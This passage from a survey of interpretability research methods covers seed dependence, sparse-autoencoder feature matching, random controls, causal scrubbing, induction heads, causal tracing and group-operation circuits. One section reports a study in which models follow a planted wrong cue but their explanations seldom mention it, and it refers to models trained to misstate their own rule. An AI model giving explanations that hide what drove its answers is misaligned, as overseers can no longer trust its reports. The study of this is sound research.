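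Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested function as well as position. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on simple stories, some with a code word that the model had to repeat later. All six models learned to do this. Xu looked for heads whose output came to vary with the code word and found a different set for each seed. In seed 42 they were all in layer 0, the first layer, and in the other five seeds they were in layers 5 to 7.

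Xu then removed the heads found in one model from another model with a different seed.

| Heads removed | Accuracy, seed 42 | Accuracy, seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 53% |
| The four found in seed 42 (layer 0) | 15% | 25% |
| The four found in seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 84% | 27% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84% | 52% |

Xu's table does not clearly support the summary that all six seeds use different heads. Seed 42 did not need the heads found in seed 271, but seed 271 lost slightly more accuracy without seed 42's heads than without its own. Xu infers that both models use the same four heads in layer 0. This would be a remarkable coincidence, since nothing in training links a head's number to its function. Alternatively, removing any four heads from layer 0 might have harmed seed 271. Xu's random control for that model removed heads only from layers 6 and 7, so it cannot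 rule this out.

Xu also found small groups of induction heads in six larger language models, including one with 7 billion parameters. This supports a general claim about function, since the models differ in design and training data. But the number of heads varied. Removing two disabled almost all of this ability in OLMo 1B, while Pythia 1B lost it completely only after Xu removed eleven. Xu studied only one training run of each model, so these differences could come from the design, the data or the seed.

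### Features across seeds

A seed can also change the tool researchers use to study a model. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features when they start from different random weights. If the SAEs are trained on the same language model and data, their disagreement affects claims about that one model. A feature that only one SAE learns may still be real, but finding it there is weak evidence that the model uses it.

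Two dictionaries could still match on broader groups of features. One SAE might have a single feature for US states, while another has separate features for western and southern states. Matching features one by one would count this as a mismatch, although both dictionaries cover the same subject. But broad groups are easier to match by chance, so researchers who compare groups would also need to report how well random groups match.

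Researchers usually match individual features by pairing each feature in one dictionary with a similar one in the other and measuring the cosine similarity of their directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does this for SAEs trained on nine versions of Pythia-70M, each trained from a different seed, so the language models differ as well as the SAEs. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was over 0.9.

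By this measure, the models seem to have learned nearly the same features. But when an SAE trained on one model received another model's activations, its reconstructions in most layers were worse than always predicting the average activation.

The paper's explanation is that the models represent the same things in rotated coordinates, like two copies of a map that face different ways. To test this, it takes the activations of two models on the same text, A_1 and A_N, and finds the rotation R that minimises

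‖A_N R − A_1‖

After this rotation, the SAE trained on the first model explained 85–99% of the variance in the other model's activations. Rotating the activations is reasonable because the residual stream has no built-in set of directions that every training run must use. If a researcher rotated the whole stream and adjusted all the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would behave almost exactly as before.

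However, reconstruction is a lenient test of whether two models share features. In a smaller model the paper also studies, an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise that had the same averages and correlations as real activations. Rotated activations from other seeds scored 98–99%. A rotation may therefore restore most of the score just by aligning the directions in which activations vary most. One control would be to fit a rotation to these directions alone, without pairing the activations by text, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

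Other tests in the paper compare the models more directly, and their results are weaker:

- After rotation, the activations of individual features in Pythia-70M had an average correlation of 0.25–0.44 across seeds, depending on the layer. This was a large improvement on less than 0.08 before rotation, but many features still behaved differently.
- In the smaller model, the paper used one seed to predict how much damage removing each component would do in another. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.52–0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99 that the paper had set in advance.
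- Directions that steered one model's output had different effects in other models. The paper recommends rotating them first, but these experiments used them without rotation, so they do not show that the remedy works.

The paper also emphasises that the rotations look completely random. This does not show that the models share features, because the best-fitting rotation between two unrelated sets of activations would probably look random too.

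Random rotations also make the high similarity between the dictionaries harder to explain. The SAEs have 4,096 features in a space of 512 dimensions. If one dictionary were a randomly rotated copy of the other, the closest match for a typical feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, not 0.9. The similarity may be high because the SAEs started from the same random weights and many features barely moved during training. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights for each SAE would test this.

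The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the paper's claim. A rotation removes much of the difference in how models from different seeds arrange their activations, but this result does not show that the models contain the same features or mechanisms.

### Random controls across seeds

Seeds also matter for random controls, where the seed determines which components the researcher removes for comparison while the model and SAE stay the same. Xu's experiments on Pythia 1B show that a single random choice can be misleading.

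Xu gave the model 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each contained a pair of tokens, A then B, and ended with another A. The model was correct if its top prediction for the next token was B, which is what induction heads predict. It was correct 4.05% of the time, and removing eleven induction heads lowered this to zero.

For the control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers by setting their output to zero. Accuracy was expected to change little, but it rose to 36.05%, about nine times the original. Xu then repeated the control with eight other random sets and did the same for two more models.

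| Model | No heads removed | Original random set | Average of eight other sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

A researcher who drew only one set of random heads for Pythia 1B could have concluded that removing such heads greatly improves this ability, or that it destroys most of it. Xu tried to find which heads in the original set had caused the increase but could not identify a consistent mechanism. In OLMo 1B, all nine sets would have led to much the same conclusion.

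The result for the induction heads in Pythia 1B still stands out, since none of the nine random sets reduced accuracy to zero. But nine sets are too few for a strict test, because the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 sets.

Xu recommends at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But you can't tell from one set how much the results would vary across others. In another test on Pythia 1B, with fewer heads, Xu's only random set gave an accuracy of 4.40%, so close to the original 4.05% that nobody following the rule would have drawn a second set.

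## Common default explanations put to tests they could fail

A random control shows whether a result is unusual, but an unusual result can fit several explanations. To refute one of them, a researcher needs a prediction fixed before the experiment, a rival explanation that predicts something else, and a threshold for deciding between the two.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the rival explanation matters, using a hypothetical translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el" when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model may be biased, but if it responds to men, the model is only following Spanish grammar. Sentences like those in the training text can't distinguish the two explanations, but a sentence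 about a male nurse could.

Researchers have tested three well-known default explanations against rivals in this way. These explanations concern how language models learn from examples in a prompt, where they store facts, and how small networks combine permutations.

### How an average can hide a wrong hypothesis

Even a test designed to reject false explanations can miss one. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about a model by replacing activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. For example, if the hypothesis is that a component only detects whether a number is greater than 3, the researcher can replace the component's activation for 5 with its activation for 8. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. The researcher makes all these replacements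 at once and compares the model's average loss before and after. A large increase counts against the hypothesis.

The forum post *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings are known, and the method often succeeds. For a program that adds four digits in a certain order, hypotheses with the wrong order generally led to a higher loss, and the loss grew with the number of mistakes.

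However, errors on different inputs can cancel out. If a model's losses on two inputs are 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes both to 2, the average loss stays the same. In one of the post's examples, a program adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is either −1 or 1. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, scrubbing replaces it at random.

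| Last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

The false hypothesis gets a perfect score, even though random answers would give an average error of 6. The post recommends checking the loss on each input, which would reveal the mistake here. Cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly, because the replacements then have more room to improve some answers.

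Checking each input cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that describe different ways of calculating the same result. Causal scrubbing can confirm that part of a program sorts a list without showing which sorting algorithm it uses. A comment on the post describes causal scrubbing as a way to work out one of a hypothesis's predictions, and adds that a false hypothesis's predictions can be true.

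### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a model may answer "late". This is called in-context learning. The default explanation is that it comes from induction heads, which promote whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Dursleys" has already appeared in the text, an induction head helps the model complete "Durs" with "leys".

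Olsson and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2022 after studying 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning on ordinary text, as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

Early in training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the same short period in which induction heads formed. Models with only one layer, which can't normally form these heads, improved very little. The team then changed the design so that each position's key could include information about the previous token, which makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models improved too. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

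The team had no ablations for large models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as medium and only correlational. They also suggested a rival explanation, in which models learn to combine information across layers at this point in training, and this ability produces both the induction heads and other mechanisms.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a more specific rival explanation. Other researchers had found heads whose outputs seem to encode the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding these outputs to a model's activations as a "function vector" can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

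To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt calculated each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and inserted the average output:

score = p(correct answer, with the head's average output inserted) − p(correct answer, without it)

Induction heads were identified by their attention patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens. Few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and seven of the 12 models had none. But the two scores were related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of heads.

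This overlap could confound an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top induction heads with averages, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they did the same to random heads, as the default explanation predicts. They then repeated the experiment, sparing any induction head that was also a top function-vector head, and vice versa.

| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
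|---|---|---|
| Usual location | early to middle layers | slightly later layers |
| Appear in Pythia models | around step 1,000 of 143,000 | around step 16,000 |
| Accuracy with ten examples after removal, models above 1 billion parameters | about the same as after removing random heads | much lower |
| Effect of removal on token-loss difference, models above 345 million parameters | larger | smaller |

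The models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and the advantage of function-vector heads grew with size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the team selected them for their causal effect on tasks like these but selected induction heads only for their attention patterns. The team used different tasks for selecting heads and for measuring accuracy, which limits this advantage. The advantage does not explain why removing the remaining induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

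A narrower version of the original claim holds for the larger models. Olsson and colleagues had defined in-context learning by the token-loss difference, and in these models induction heads do affect that measure more than function-vector heads do. In their smallest models, Yin and Steinhardt found that neither kind of head affected it more than random heads did. The mistake was to assume that induction heads must also drive learning from a few examples.

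Induction heads may also help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models learn the simpler induction mechanism first and build the more effective function-vector mechanism from it. Removing induction heads during training would test this. If they are right, function-vector heads should then form later or not at all.

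### Where a model stores a fact

According to another default, a language model stores a fact in the layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022, together with the editing method ROME. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. The model reads the prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
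2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher keeps the noise but restores the original activations for one token in a few neighbouring layers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring some activations raises the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. Averaged over many facts, the effects for MLPs were strongest in the early and middle layers. ROME can replace a fact with a false one by editing those layers, which seemed to support the idea that the model stores facts there.

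Hase and colleagues tested a prediction that averages can't check. If tracing shows where a model stores a particular fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its own tracing effect is strongest. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly, and tried to replace each one in nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

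rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The tracing effect turned out to be almost useless for predicting this score.

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

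These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from failed edits in that layer, which left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

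Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, which is the task most like tracing itself. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another method of locating facts.

Hase and colleagues still defend causal tracing as a way to study where a model carries information while it processes a prompt. For example, tracing had highlighted the MLP activations at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They think editing instead shows where an intervention can best change the output. An edit in one layer may override information from several others, so editing could put a fact in many layers even if the model stores it in only some of them.

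The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described may be another reason why edits work in so many places.

The results leave open whether GPT-J stores facts where causal tracing suggests. A successful ROME edit in a layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there, because ROME succeeds in nearly every layer.

### Two explanations of how networks combine permutations

Nobody can check an explanation of a language model on every possible input, but this is possible for small networks that combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of items, and applying two in a row has the same effect as a single permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to combine them has 14,400 possible input pairs. The permutations form a group, a set of operations in which combining any two gives another member of the set. Modular addition is a simpler task of the same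 kind.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task with representation theory. This branch of mathematics assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every permutation g, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. For inputs a and b, the network would give each possible answer c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

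where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a common choice of four-by-four matrices, the trace has a simple meaning. It is the number of items that c puts in the same place as the correct answer does, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4 and no other answer scores more than 2.

Chughtai and colleagues had substantial evidence for this account. In their main network, the four-by-four matrices, together with a set of single numbers that indicate whether a permutation is even or odd, explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the four-by-four product ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. However, this product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons.

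In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron checks whether the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, a set of permutations that share a certain property. One coset, for example, contains every permutation that moves item 1 to position 5.

A neuron can check for this coset by comparing just two positions, the one where the first permutation puts item 1 and the one from which the second permutation moves an item to position 5. If they are the same, item 1 ends up in position 5. The neuron gives positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first permutation and the negatives of those values for the second, then adds the values of the two positions.

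| Position after the first permutation | Position that the second moves to 5 | Sum | Item 1 ends in position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 | no |
| 4 | 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 | no |

The neuron's activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron alone cannot distinguish the last case from a match. A second neuron with the opposite signs corrects this. A network can identify the answer by checking all 25 combinations of item and position.

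The two accounts predict nearly the same logits, because the number of cosets that c shares with the correct answer is the number of items they both put in the same place, which is the trace plus 1. The close match between the logits and the traces is therefore weak evidence for matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection, and they found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, apart from the single numbers that represent even and odd.

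Other results favour cosets. For more than 99.2% of neurons, grouping the permutations by coset reduced the variation in the neuron's values, usually to almost nothing. The coset account predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the networks, because one neuron could then replace two. The team made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell. They point out that matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this improvement.

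### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account was partly right. In their explanation, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. The four-by-four matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors, one for each item, and each neuron uses one of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Each neuron uses a single type of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and its values are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found.

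The explanation also solves a puzzle in the earlier work, where networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The more common set needs only five vectors and at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that tries to prove how accurate a network is. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that works exactly as described. For each pair of inputs, it then calculates two numbers:

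- The margin is how far the idealised network's logit for the correct answer exceeds its highest logit for a wrong one.
- The error bound is the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.

If the margin is larger than the error bound, the real network must be right. For example, with a margin of 5 and an error bound of 3, the correct answer still leads by at least 2. If the error bound were 6, the program couldn't guarantee that the network is right. The share of input pairs with a guarantee is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

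A false explanation can't produce a bound above the true accuracy, because the program always compares the idealised network with the real weights. An explanation that merely sounds right will usually fail because its idealised network differs too much from the real one. The program must also be faster than trying every input, which would give the exact accuracy without any explanation. Wu and colleagues' explanation saves time because the idealised network treats all input pairs symmetrically, so checking one pair gives the margin for all of them.

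They tested 100 networks trained on permutations of five items.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The average was 50.4% because the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and almost nothing for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Without the networks that deviated, the average guarantee was 91.7%. But they identified the deviations after seeing which proofs had failed, so the fairer measure of success is the 45% of networks with guarantees of at least 95%.

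A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weak evidence against it. Turning an informal explanation into a proof requires many choices, and one overly cautious choice can make the bound too low to be useful. The coset explanation leaves several of the network's weights unspecified, so the program had to use worst-case values for them. The explanation's score of 0% therefore shows that it is incomplete, but the networks may still use cosets.

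Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked the way the coset explanation describes, and the results went in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, their results were only weak evidence for it.

More recent theory supports part of the original proposal. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. They proved that, for any finite group and under an idealised form of training, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation, meaning a set of matrices that can't be split into smaller sets. However, the networks in the earlier studies used ReLU, and the theorem does not show that a network multiplies the matrices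 as Chughtai and colleagues proposed. McCracken and colleagues suggest a link from the other direction, since they think networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets.

### Controls that remove the variable itself

Proofs like these are not yet practical for language models, so researchers studying those models depend on controls. Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes in *What Would Falsify It?* that a control should resemble the original experiment as closely as possible but contain no information about the variable the claim concerns.

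Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to models that explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was wrong. This cue made three models choose X 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. The text of an explanation may not reveal what caused an answer, as the models trained to give a false account of their rule showed. So Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs that the cue still influenced the explanation.

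| Apparent evidence | Alternative reason | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for producing any text | Similar components from the same layers |
| Inserting activations from the answer changes the explanation | Any inserted activations would do this | Activations from a prompt with a different cue |
| A direction in the activations reveals the cue | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels |

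For the last kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh set the thresholds before opening the test data. The effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and most of it had to disappear in the control:

R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the real direction|

The claim passed only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R was below 0.5 and the control's effect was less than a tenth of the effect of changing the cue.

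The scrambled labels were the most useful control. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction explained about 95% of the variation in activations between different cues. In all three seeds, removing it affected the model more than removing a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so the result failed this control. The effect was also only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

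None of the three models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed in one type of experiment, but the edits along the real direction were about 3 to 12 times as large as those in the controls. Eftekharizadeh did not change the rule afterwards and reported both the pass and the size difference. Failing this standard means only "not established", because the cue might influence the explanation by a route the experiment did not test.

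The same standard applies to the claim that large models learn from examples in the prompt because certain heads perform induction. The control heads should come from the same layers and have similar function-vector scores, but perform little induction. If removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points and removing the control heads lowered it by 4, R would be 0.4. The claim would pass only if the experiment were precise enough to put the upper end of the interval for R below 0.5.

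Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that models above 1 billion parameters would fail the test. When they left the function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random ones, which would put R close to 1. They did not match the random heads by layer or function-vector score, so their control is less strict than the standard requires. The verdict would again be "not established", because other heads might take over when the induction heads are missing, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit.
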